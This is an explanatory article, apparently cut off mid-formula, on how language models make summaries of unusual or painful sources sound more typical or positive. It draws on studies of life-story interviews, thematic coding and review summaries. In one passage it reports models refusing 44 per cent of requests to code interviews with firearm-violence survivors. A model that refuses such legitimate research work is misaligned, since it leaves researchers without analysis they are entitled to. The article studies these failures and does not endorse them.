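# How language models describe unusual or negative inputs as more typical or more positive than they are

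## What the bias is, and how it differs from other errors

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. People use them to summarise documents, caption pictures, label emotions and retell what others have reported. When the material is unusual or unhappy, the description often comes out more ordinary or more cheerful than the material. An invented example shows the pattern. A woman writes about a week away:

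> We took the cottage in November because my brother had booked it before he died. It rained. My mother would not go into the restaurant, so every evening we ate tinned peaches in the car. On the Thursday we found a dead seal and she sat beside it for an hour. I would not go again.

A model summarises this as follows:

> The writer and her mother enjoyed a relaxing week at a seaside cottage, with simple meals, time on the beach and a memorable wildlife encounter, despite some rain.

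The woman's account is the *source*, meaning the text, picture or recording that the model describes. It is also an *atypical input*, a source that departs from what is common for its kind. The summary describes a more typical holiday than the account does, which is a *typicality shift*. It is also more favourable or hopeful than the account, which is a *positivity shift*. *Valence* is how negative or positive a text, picture or feeling is. *Flattening* is a narrowing of range across several sources, where the model describes both strongly negative and strongly positive ones as nearer the middle.

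A summary can make an account more typical without making it more positive, or the reverse. The summary could have read: "A disappointing family holiday with bad weather and poor food, which the writer would not repeat." That is roughly as negative as the account, but it is more typical because it reduces the account to the standard holiday complaint and leaves out the brother, the peaches and the seal. It could instead have read: "In the cottage her late brother had booked, the writer and her mother shared tinned peaches in the car each night and kept a tender vigil beside a dead seal." This version keeps all the odd details and shifts only the tone, which is now warm.

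Flattening can only be seen by comparing at least two sources. Suppose another guest spent a week alone in the same cottage counting freight trains, and wrote that it was the happiest week of her life. One summary keeps the seal but calls the first guest's week "a little sad", and the other keeps the trains but calls the second guest's week "fairly pleasant". The odd details survive, but the range of feeling has narrowed. The bleak account has become more positive and the happy one less positive, so the pair may be no more favourable overall than before. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change it recorded in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral.

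### Where a model's idea of the typical comes from

In *pretraining*, one stage of a language model's learning, an algorithm uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "Mary had a little", which is likely to continue with "lamb". Knowing how things usually go helps a model make such predictions. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) found that pretrained models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. The models were less consistent when both events were possible and one was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. A model's *generic knowledge* is what it has learned in this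 way about a kind of thing before it sees the particular source. This knowledge reflects what people write about, and, as Kauf and her colleagues point out, how often events appear in text is a poor guide to how often they happen in the world.

After pretraining, developers train the model on example answers so that it follows instructions. The next stage is *preference training*. In its classic form, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments so that it can score new answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and tone is part of style.

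### A simple model of the shift

The pull toward the typical case can be written as a weighted average:

description = w × source + (1 − w) × typical case

Here w is the weight on the source, between 0 and 1. If valence runs from −1 to +1, the woman's account is at −0.8, the typical holiday is at +0.2, and w is 0.7, then the description has a valence of 0.7 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.56 + 0.06 = −0.50. The description is still negative, but 0.30 less so than her account. The valence shifts by (1 − w) times the distance between the source and the typical case, so a slightly dull holiday at +0.1 would shift by only 0.03, while an ecstatic one at +0.9 would drop to 0.69. Where the typical case is gloomy, as with funerals, the description of a cheerful account would be sadder than the account itself.

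Psychologists use this formula for human memory. *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory* (Xu, Hemmer and Zhang, 2024) builds on a model in which people average a noisy memory with the centre of its category, so someone recalling the exact orange-red of a robin's breast reports a colour nearer to a standard red. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) fits a version of the formula to language models' estimates of line lengths, distances and durations. Each of those estimates is a single number, while a summary of a holiday contains much more information. The formula describes a language model's outputs and doesn't explain how the model produces them.

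Statisticians call such a pull *shrinkage*, and it is often the right thing to do. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson retell a well-known baseball example in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*. The task is to predict eighteen players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their first 45 times at bat. With so few attempts, luck accounts for some of the spread. Moving every player's prediction toward the group average of 0.265 gives better results overall than using the raw averages, even though it lowers the prediction for Roberto Clemente, who had started at 0.400.

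The word "overall" matters here. Suppose a reading of the source carries random noise with standard deviation σ, and the true value lies at distance d from the typical case. Taking the reading at face value gives an expected squared error of σ². Shrinking it gives

w²σ² + (1 − w)²d²

Shrinkage reduces the noise term but adds a term that grows with the square of the distance, d. At w = 0.7, shrinkage helps as long as d is less than about 2.4σ and does harm beyond that. If holidays follow a bell curve and 0.7 is the best weight for the noise at hand, about 88 per cent of holidays gain from shrinkage, and the most unusual 12 per cent lose. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) makes the general point that the standard shrinkage estimators come with no guarantee for individual cases and do much worse than the raw figures for cases far from the bulk. Statisticians have responded with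 estimators that cap how far any one case may move.

Shrinkage is justified only when there is noise, and the right amount depends on how much there is. The best weight on the source is the variance among real cases divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. For w = 0.7 to be right, the noise variance would have to be about 43 per cent of the true variance among holidays. That might be so for an account half-heard over a bad telephone line, but it is hard to see how it could be for a paragraph of plain English that ends "I would not go again." If the noise variance is 1 per cent of the true variance, the best weight is about 0.99, and the description should be at −0.79.

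Some evidence suggests that models rely less on their defaults when the text is informative. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's next-word predictions depend on the raw frequency of words. This dependence was strong at the start of a passage and fell as coherent text built up. It stayed strong when the researchers shuffled the words, and it jumped back when they spliced in a different article halfway. Larger models generally depended less on frequency. Word frequency is a much cruder default than an idea of the typical holiday, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, it makes lack of information a weak explanation for the bias when the source is long and clear.

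### Slope and intercept

With many sources and their descriptions, one can plot the valence of each description against the valence of its source and draw a line:

output valence = a + b × source valence

A faithful describer has a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means flattening. A uniform rise at all levels, with b at 1 and a above 0, means a positivity shift with no flattening. The weighted average above is one such line, with b equal to w and a equal to (1 − w) times the typical valence, which is 0.06 in the example. A single description cannot tell these patterns apart, as the bleak holiday shows:

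| Source valence | Flattening (a = 0.06, b = 0.7) | Uniform rise (a = 0.30, b = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.8 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| +0.6 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The two lines give the same value for the woman's account but different values for everyone else's. A mixture of the two is also possible. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.7, the bleak holiday rises to −0.36, while a happy one at +0.6 barely changes, to 0.62. Someone who looked only at sad sources would mistake this mixture for pure optimism.

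The straight line is a simplification. In the human memory experiments that Xu and colleagues set out to explain, very atypical members of a category drifted toward its centre less than typical ones did. Their example is a penguin in a park, which people remember accurately because it clearly doesn't belong with the sparrows. A language model might likewise distort a sufficiently strange source less, in which case it would describe a bizarre holiday more accurately than a mildly odd one.

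### How a true summary can still shift

The summary at the start of this section contains a falsehood, since nobody in the account enjoyed anything. But the bias can also occur in a summary that is entirely true, such as this one, which makes the trip sound ordinary through omission alone: "The writer and her mother spent a week at a seaside cottage in November, ate in the car and went to the beach." *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are hard to catch because a missing fact, unlike an invented claim, leaves nothing on the page to check. Every summary leaves things out, but the omissions amount to a bias when models drop odd or painful details more often than ordinary details of equal importance.

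Softer wording can also make an input seem more positive than it is. For example, "I would not go again" becomes "she has no plans to return", which is accurate but much milder.

Changed emphasis is subtler, because all the facts may survive. A summary can spend its first two sentences on the cottage and the beach and put the brother's death in a subordinate clause at the end. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studies such changes in news summaries under the name of framing. In one example, the human-written summary reports that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while the machine-written one leads with "a growing scandal". Both fit the facts, and standard measures of summary quality largely miss the difference. The emphasis there made the news more alarming, so changed emphasis doesn't always make things sound more positive.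 Emphasis can also change through the narrator's stance, as when the rewritten personal narratives in *Voice Under Revision* (2026) moved away from events and toward distanced, abstract reflection. A model's *default framing* is the angle, tone or themes it selects when the prompt does not specify them.

### Errors that look similar

Random errors can fall in either direction. If a model misjudges the woman's account as −0.9 on one occasion and −0.7 on the next, the mistakes cancel over many summaries. Averaging does not remove a shift, and collecting more summaries makes it easier to see.

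This bias is distinct from factual error, though a single mistake can involve both. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) sorts factual errors into material absent from the source, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things, and contradictions of the source. The true but ordinary summary of the cottage week contains none of these. A summary can also get a fact wrong without making anything more typical or more pleasant. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists a summary that named Cohen's kappa as a paper's measure of agreement between annotators, when the paper had used Krippendorff's alpha. This is a factual error, and it may also be a shift toward the typical, because kappa is the more familiar statistic, but one instance is not enough to tell.

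*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery of them. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) apply the label only when the user has given some cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-image, the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the response less truthful or less independent in judgment. In the standard example, from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats it. The error in the holiday summary needs no such cue. The only opinion the writer gives is that the week was bad, so sycophancy would have made the summary bleaker. The two errors do coincide if someone pastes in the same account and asks for a summary of "our lovely week".

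Group stereotypes also replace a particular case with a general one, but the general case is a belief about a category of people. Nothing in the cottage example depends on the woman's nationality or age. Changing only the group label in the source tests for a stereotype. If the description changes in ways the label does not warrant, the model is stereotyping. If the description is equally bland for every group, the model is shifting it toward a typical holiday.

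Low variety means that a model gives similar answers when the same request is repeated. Ten summaries of the woman's account may be nearly identical and all faithful, or they may differ in every sentence and all be too cheerful. Flattening makes descriptions of different sources too similar to each other, so ten summaries of a single source cannot reveal it.

Of the other errors, cheerful replies to distress are the easiest to confuse with a positivity shift. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel examine supportive conversations in which the reply dismisses the person's trouble, plays it down with generic advice, or offers unrealistic hope. One of their examples tells a student who has failed a test three times that self-belief will make everything "magically work out". This is a poor reply, but it does not misreport what the student wrote. We judge a reply by whether it suits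 the person's need, and a description by whether it matches its source. A model could send the woman at the cottage a tactlessly cheerful message and still summarise her week correctly for someone else, or it could send her a kind reply and wrongly report that she had a nice time.

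## Life stories and research interviews

Psychologists and social scientists often interview people at length and read the transcripts for patterns. The reading can take months, so some researchers now have a language model write summaries. If nobody checks the summaries against the transcripts, any distortion in them ends up in the findings. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk using life stories that contain murder, addiction and abuse as well as happy childhoods and long marriages.

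Subbiah and colleagues start from *positionality*, the idea that researchers' backgrounds influence what they find in someone else's story. Papers in the field often include a statement describing the researchers' age, race or upbringing. A language model has no upbringing to describe, so Subbiah and colleagues instead propose a "positionality portrait", a set of measurements that compare a model's summaries with the interviews and show whether the differences depend on who is speaking.

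### The interviews and the summaries

The interviews come from the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood, in which psychologists at Northwestern University followed 163 Black and white adults from the Chicago area for nine years. Early in the first interview, interviewers ask participants to think about their life as if it were a book or novel and to describe it chapter by chapter. Subbiah and colleagues could automatically isolate this part for 154 people, who spoke an average of about 3,000 words each.

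The interviews are private, so the researchers could use only models that ran on their own secure machines. They chose three small models from 2024: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model summarised every interview five times, with some randomness so that the summaries varied.

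The prompt asked for five to seven sentences on "How does this person find meaning in life?", followed by a list of "Core Values". This wording already favors hopeful answers. A list of core values is an odd place to record that a person finds life meaningless, and a model that answers "resilience" is partly doing what the prompt asked.

The paper prints one pair of summaries of the same interview. In the human-written one, a woman remembers a very happy childhood, but her parents struggled for money and both her brothers had severe health problems. The training for her first job overwhelmed her so much that she turned the job down. In the Llama-8B summary, she held various administrative roles and "eventually became a top performer". It doesn't mention her brothers, her parents' money problems or the job she turned down. Its themes are family, hard work, determination, gratitude, resilience,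 personal growth, simplicity and contentment. Some of these omissions were unavoidable because the Llama-8B summary is much shorter, but it does mention ballroom dancing.

### How the portrait works

ROUGE scores measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with the interview's. ROUGE-1 is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the interview, so a 100-word summary with 60 such words scores 0.60. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. A low score on either means that the summary departs from the speaker's wording.

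A model can change the words and keep the meaning, so the researchers also use BERTScore. This measure represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, pairs each word of the summary with the closest match in the interview, and averages the closeness of the pairs. "They had canned fruit in the vehicle" would score well against "we ate tinned peaches in the car", though they share few words. For both kinds of measure, the researchers average the scores of each person's five summaries, then average across each group (Black women, Black men, white women and white men).

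The next step concerns psychological states. One word list, LIWC, counts words on subjects such as family, work and leisure. Another, VAD, rates words for valence, for arousal (from bored to excited) and for dominance (from weak to powerful). A third tool estimates how warm and how competent a text makes someone appear. For each of these scores, the researchers calculate a relative change:

change = 2 × (summary score − interview score) / (|summary score| + |interview score|)

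If 2 per cent of a man's words concern his family and his five summaries average 4 per cent, the change is 2 × (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. Halving the share would give −0.67. If the subject disappears from all five summaries, the change is −2, whether the man mentioned it once or talked about it for an hour.

The last step compares the themes in the lists of core values. The researchers run the models again with one added sentence that gives the interviewee's race and gender. For each theme, they count the people for whom it appears in at least one of the five new lists, subtract the number for whom it appears in at least one of the original lists, and divide by the size of the group. If "hard work" originally appears for 20 people in a group of 40 and then for 26, the shift is +0.15. The interview is the same both times, so apart from random variation, the difference comes from the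 added sentence.

A coloured chart then shows which groups' scores rose more than others'. It therefore captures unequal treatment but can miss a shift that affects everybody. If a model made all 154 life stories equally more cheerful, the valence row of its chart would be blank. Evidence for a general shift towards positivity has to come from elsewhere in the study, mainly from the most common themes and from people who read the interviews.

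### What the portraits showed

Word overlap was similar for all four groups, but semantic similarity differed. With Llama-3B, summaries of white men's stories were closer in meaning to the interviews than summaries of Black men's and Black women's stories. With Llama-8B, they were closer than summaries of white women's stories. With Qwen, summaries of Black men's stories scored lower than those of every other group. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that this may be because white men and mainstream white English are overrepresented in training text. They add that dialect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since summaries of white women's stories often scored as low as those of Black participants' stories.

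Valence rose more for white men than for other groups. The researchers interpret this and the shifts in arousal and dominance as a sign that the models alter men's emotional expression in particular. The larger rise in valence could also occur if a model flattens everyone's stories in the same way and white men told bleaker stories on average. For example, if the summary's valence is 0.2 + 0.7 × the interview's valence on a scale from 0 to 1, a story at 0.50 rises to 0.55, a relative change of 0.095, while a story at 0.60 rises to 0.62, a relative change of only 0.033. The plot of output valence against source valence described earlier would distinguish the two explanations.

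Adding the label changed how often some themes appeared. In Llama-8B's lists, "hard work" became more common for white men and less common for white women. For Black men, self-awareness or growth became less common in all three models. Such changes fit the earlier description of stereotypes better than that of a general typicality shift, because they depend on the group. Some may also be due to chance. The portraits cover 20 themes, four groups and three models, and at 95 per cent confidence about a dozen of these 240 comparisons would look significant by chance unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The result for Black men is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in all three models.

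Before any label was added to the prompt, the most common themes were resilience, family and personal growth. Subbiah and colleagues connect this to the models' known tendency to end stories on a positive note, but say the counts mix what people really said with what the models added. What people really said could account for a large part of the counts. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* found that 71 of 107 American students and 15 of 25 British students told the story of a turning point in their lives as a move from something bad to something good. A faithful summary of such a story would mention growth.

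A human analysis of the Foley interviews found material that a list of broad themes can leave out. In *I want to lift my people up*, Mayukha, Guzman and colleagues (2024) read the first-year interviews of 70 Black participants for passages about race. The interviewers had not asked about race, and eight of the nine were white, yet all 70 participants referred to it at least indirectly. A sense of belonging to a supportive community appeared in 94 per cent of the interviews, and a vivid memory of a racist encounter in 37 per cent.

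One man in that analysis, James, remembers white people shooting at him and other Black children on their way to school. A teacher had her pupils learn poems that they could recite in hard times. James later chose a college near his mother so that he could help look after her, and became a school superintendent. The themes of resilience, family and personal growth fit James, but they would also fit the ballroom dancer. Mayukha and colleagues searched for racial content across the whole interview, whereas the models were given only the life chapters, so the two sets of themes are not directly comparable. Measuring how much of the "resilience" came from the models would require coding the same life chapters by hand.

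### The missing brother and the missing abuse

Three psychology students who already worked with the Foley material, one of them a doctoral student, read eight interviews in full and judged the models' summaries. The interviewees were two Black women, two Black men, two white women and two white men. The raters scored the summaries from 1 to 4 on accuracy, warmth of tone and how competent the interviewee seemed, and noted any stereotypes.

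| Model | Accuracy | Warmth | Competence | Gender stereotype | Racial stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | 3.12 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 21% | 10% |
| Llama-3B | 2.71 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.71 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 23% | 10% |

On the accuracy scale, 3 means mostly accurate with some unclear details, and 2 means the summary misrepresents details. All three models scored better on women's stories than on men's. The warmth scores are fairly low, so an affectionate tone does not explain why the summaries were positive.

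Subbiah and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more biased, because Llama-8B had more stereotypes than Llama-3B (10 per cent against 4 per cent). But there were only eight interviews, each with two or three raters, so the difference may come down to one or two judgments. The raters also agreed only moderately. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 74 per cent when the researchers counted only whether a score was in the upper or lower half of the scale.

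The clearest evidence of a positivity shift is the raters' repeated written comments that the models omitted or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother. Another summary mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. Another left out that a woman had been molested as a child, though she had talked about it in depth.

The raters first believed that the summaries covered the entire interviews, but the models had received only the life chapters. Subbiah and colleagues therefore discarded two questions, on completeness and on significant omissions, along with the written comments that the misunderstanding had made unfair. The complaint about painful events was still common in the remaining comments. This makes the examples credible, but the discarded questions could have shown how often the summaries left out such events. The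 study also didn't count how often they left out equally important happy events.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful content, could explain the missing abuse. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* They asked two Llama models, including the same Llama-3.1-8B, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. On average the models refused 44 per cent of the requests, most often because of violence they classed as too graphic. They also refused because of sexual content, discussion of race and one racial slur that the speakers had not used as an insult. Such refusals are easier to notice than an omission from a fluent summary.

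Safety training is a weaker explanation for the rest of the pattern. It should have affected the father's murder more than the brother's death, yet only the brother's death was left out. Models also don't always fail with dark material. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* describes a test of a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 38 "psychosocial autopsy" interviews, which researchers use to reconstruct a person's life before a suicide. About 80 per cent of the model's summaries were adequate or good.

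Two other errors in the Foley summaries made interviewees' stories more negative. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive interactions with white people, and a summary said the interviewee had a "hatred for white people". The error resembles a racial stereotype, but one example without a comparison across groups cannot establish the cause. In another interview, a man described doing well at school before family troubles contributed to his addiction. A model wrote that his entire life had revolved around addiction. This made his story bleaker and more stereotypical, and it left out both the good years and the explanation for what followed.

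### From "ableism" to "discrimination"

In *thematic analysis*, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages of an interview transcript and then group the codes into themes. A code may be only two or three words long, so the choice between a specific word and a general one matters a great deal.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compared a human analyst with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than those in the Foley study. Both analysed interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. One student worried that such robots might have hidden viewpoints "like sexism, racism, and ableism" (prejudice against disabled people). The human analyst coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and the model coded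 it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination".

The model's code is accurate, since ableism is a form of discrimination, but it is still a typicality shift because a reader who sees only the general word will tend to picture its most common cases. Suppose that, of every 100 remarks about discriminatory machines, 60 concern race, 35 concern sex and 5 concern disability. A reader who sees "ableism" knows that the remark concerns disability, but a reader who sees "discrimination" would give that only a 5 per cent chance. In information theory, the loss is the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.05, or about 4.3 bits. Replacing "racism" with "discrimination" would lose only about 0.7 bits, so the general word removes far more information from the unusual case than from the common one. The tone hardly changes, so there is little or no positivity shift.

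Markelius and colleagues call the change "semantic sanitisation". Their automatic similarity measure did not detect it, and gave this pair the highest score of all the pairs of human and model codes, 0.639. Such a measure is meant to place "ableism" near "discrimination", which is a reason for caution about the semantic similarity scores in the positionality portrait.

The human analyst also lost some detail in this example, grouping two of the three prejudices the student named under "other biases". The analyst kept ableism because they were an expert on disability in education and the study was about disabled students. The model lost the detail that mattered most for this study, even though the researchers had told it who the participants were.

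Markelius and colleagues had one researcher closely examine only six remarks, the three where the human and model codes were most similar and the three where they were least similar. For some of these remarks, the model's code was more specific. When a student said that a robot had not let them continue with questions, the human code was "Lifelike" and the model's was "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking". Another student praised encouragement that "soothes anxiety somewhat". The model's code mentioned both the encouragement and the anxiety, while the human code was "Breaks it down". The researcher marked the model down in both cases for paraphrasing instead of interpreting. That may be a fair criticism of its thematic analysis, but neither of the model's codes makes the student's experience sound more typical than it was.

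### Fewer and broader codes

*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of health services, found that a human and a model picked the same quotations, but that the model often overgeneralised their meaning.

Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, compared a human team's codes with those from a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both coded interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, an injury that leaves many women incontinent. The tool produced 39 codes and the team produced 54. The team had equivalents for 35 of the tool's codes, but 19 of the team's codes had no equivalent in the tool's set.

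The themes differed more than the counts suggest. For women's experiences of living with fistula, the model produced "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which a person could guess without reading the interviews. The themes that people identified included "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". Replacing "self-hatred" with "emotional impact" is both a typicality shift and a positivity shift, because the general phrase also covers much milder feelings.

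When Pechilis and colleagues gave the model the human codebook, it still produced general themes, and it cut one quotation short. A woman recalled people telling her that she would never heal and was meant to die. The model's excerpt left out her next sentence, in which she asked herself why she did not kill herself. The excerpt was still bleak, but it didn't show how those words had affected her.

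The comparison of code counts favoured the human codebook, because the team drew part of it from the interview guide and existing theories of behaviour, which the language model didn't have when it produced its 39 codes. The language model also analysed each interview separately and then condensed the 17 analyses into one, so its final account had been summarised twice. In the weighted-average model described earlier, a weight of 0.7 on the source in each round leaves 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) after two rounds, so about half of what made a story unusual would be lost even if neither round looked especially distorted.

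The procedure can produce broad themes in other ways. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, had a small model analyse 291 segments of Danish interviews about family life. The model averaged 2.33 codes per segment, compared with 1.85 for a human, but it produced only 10 themes, while the human produced 19. Their program built its first themes from a dozen random codes and then tried to fit later codes into the existing themes. One theme, "Struggles in Education", ended up including a code about children's limited access to healthcare. A procedure like this can also obscure views that only a few people hold, which is also a problem with public consultations.

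In Zhu and colleagues' study of interviews with survivors of firearm violence, the models initially produced about 3,000 different codes on average, compared with 41 initial human codes. In the best run of each model, those codes included a match for all 11 of the humans' final codes, which is not very surprising given how many there were. After a program had grouped the codes and the model had named the groups, only 36 per cent of the human codes still had a match. Much of the specific content from the first pass disappeared when the codes were merged.

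Newer models can differ from human analysts more in emphasis than in detail. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a coding tool based on ChatGPT on a focus group of seven people with long-term health conditions. When the models applied a fixed list of codes, they agreed with an expert panel about as often as human analysts did (93.5 and 92.7 per cent of the time, respectively). When they developed their own codes, they tended to treat the participants' complaints as faults in a system, while the human analysts paid more attention to how people felt. One participant asked about a proposed health app, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?" The models turned this into a requirement for flexible, adaptive programs, which only one of the two human analysts had coded separately.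 The group was discussing AI in healthcare, a subject that probably appears often in the models' training data, so their default framing may have suited this conversation better than it would suit a story about a brother's death.

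## Summaries and rewrites of reviews, news interviews and essays

Life-story interviews are long and private, so the studies of them rely on a few people closely reading a few summaries. Product reviews and news interviews are shorter and easy to obtain, so a program can compare the tone of thousands of summaries with that of their sources. This gives a better idea of how often models change the tone and in which direction, though a program analyzes text much more crudely than the students who noticed the missing brother.

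### How often the tone changes

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. The interviews come from MediaSum, a public collection for testing summaries. In November 2025 the team revised the paper to add two models and an experiment with shoppers, and renamed it *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*.

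The interviews were a random sample. The July version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* describes the reviews as random too, but the team told peer reviewers that it had picked the 1,000 longest reviews that fit within the models' limits. These averaged about 2,180 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. Reviews that long probably mix praise and complaints more than most reviews do.

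Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The *framing-change fraction* is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of their source:

φ = (1/n) × Σ 1[label of source i ≠ label of summary i]

Here n is the number of summaries, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. If 160 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their source, φ is 16 per cent.

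| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (added later) | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B (added later) | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The average for the first four models is 21.86 per cent. Adding Qwen and Gemma raises it to 26.42 per cent, the main figure in the newer version. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a news article from the team's university, applies a figure of 26.5 per cent to reviews, but the average is about 22 per cent for reviews alone and about 30 per cent for interviews. Gemma changed the tone more often than the Llama models, although it is several times their size. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

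The three labels are coarse. If a model raises a bleak account from −0.8 to −0.5, as in the cottage example, both versions are labeled negative, so φ counts no change. A lukewarm review near the border between two labels can count as changed after a slight rewording. The measure also covers only one kind of framing. Pastorino and Moosavi's donkey meat summary changed the emphasis of the news, but a program would probably label both versions negative.

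A summary with a different sentiment label from its review isn't always a mistake. One customer in the study liked a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers and found it fast, light and attractive, but complained about the storage and battery and returned it. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the apps, most of the faults and the return, but left out the tablet's speed and looks. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary's negative tone was arguably right, since the customer returned the tablet.

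GPT-4o-mini's labels are uncertain for mixed reviews like this one. Alessa and colleagues checked the model on 500 reviews by sorting its estimates and the customers' star ratings into three classes, and the two matched 92 per cent of the time. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs* (2025) tested mixed statements by adding a clause of the opposite tone to 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews. A positive addition to a negative statement swayed both people and models more than a negative addition to a positive one. The label of a mixed review may therefore depend on how the customer combined the praise and the complaints.

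One of the paper's peer reviewers also objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and the team agreed that they could not say whether people would do better. Anyone who reduces 1,600 words to a few lines will sometimes change the tone, so part of the 26 per cent may be due to summarising itself rather than to the language models.

### Which way the tone moved

The July version breaks the changes down by direction. Each figure is a share of all the summaries in its row.

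| Source and model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Neutral to negative | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Reviews, Llama-8B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Reviews, Llama-3B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Reviews, Phi-3 | 21.2% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
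| Interviews, GPT-3.5 | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Interviews, Llama-8B | 2.3% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Interviews, Llama-3B | 2.3% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Interviews, Phi-3 | 2.4% | 13.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In the reviews, upward changes don't far outnumber downward ones, as they would if the models made everything more cheerful. For GPT-3.5, 7.9 per cent of summaries became more favourable and 8.1 per cent became less favourable. The figures are also close for Llama-3B (7.6 and 7.3 per cent). Downward changes are more common for Llama-8B (6.5 per cent up and 8.0 per cent down) and especially for Phi-3 (10.7 and 23.8 per cent).

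Flattening fits the reviews better. It would make both positive and negative reviews neutral and leave most neutral ones unchanged. GPT-3.5 moved 11.3 per cent of the reviews to neutral and 3.1 per cent from neutral to positive or negative. For Phi-3, the figures are 28.1 and 2.4 per cent.

The news interviews give only weak evidence of flattening, except perhaps for Phi-3. The most common change from interview to summary was from negative to neutral, as expected from flattening, but the reverse change was nearly as common. If many interviews are close to the border between the two labels, small differences in wording will move some across it in each direction. The net shift toward neutral was 0.9 percentage points for Llama-8B, 2.2 for Llama-3B, 2.6 for GPT-3.5 and 5.8 for Phi-3.

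The table can also mislead about negative reviews, because its percentages are shares of *all* summaries. Someone who relies on summaries to find out about faulty products needs to know how often a negative review loses its negative tone:

share of negative sources softened = (negative to neutral + negative to positive) / share of sources that are negative

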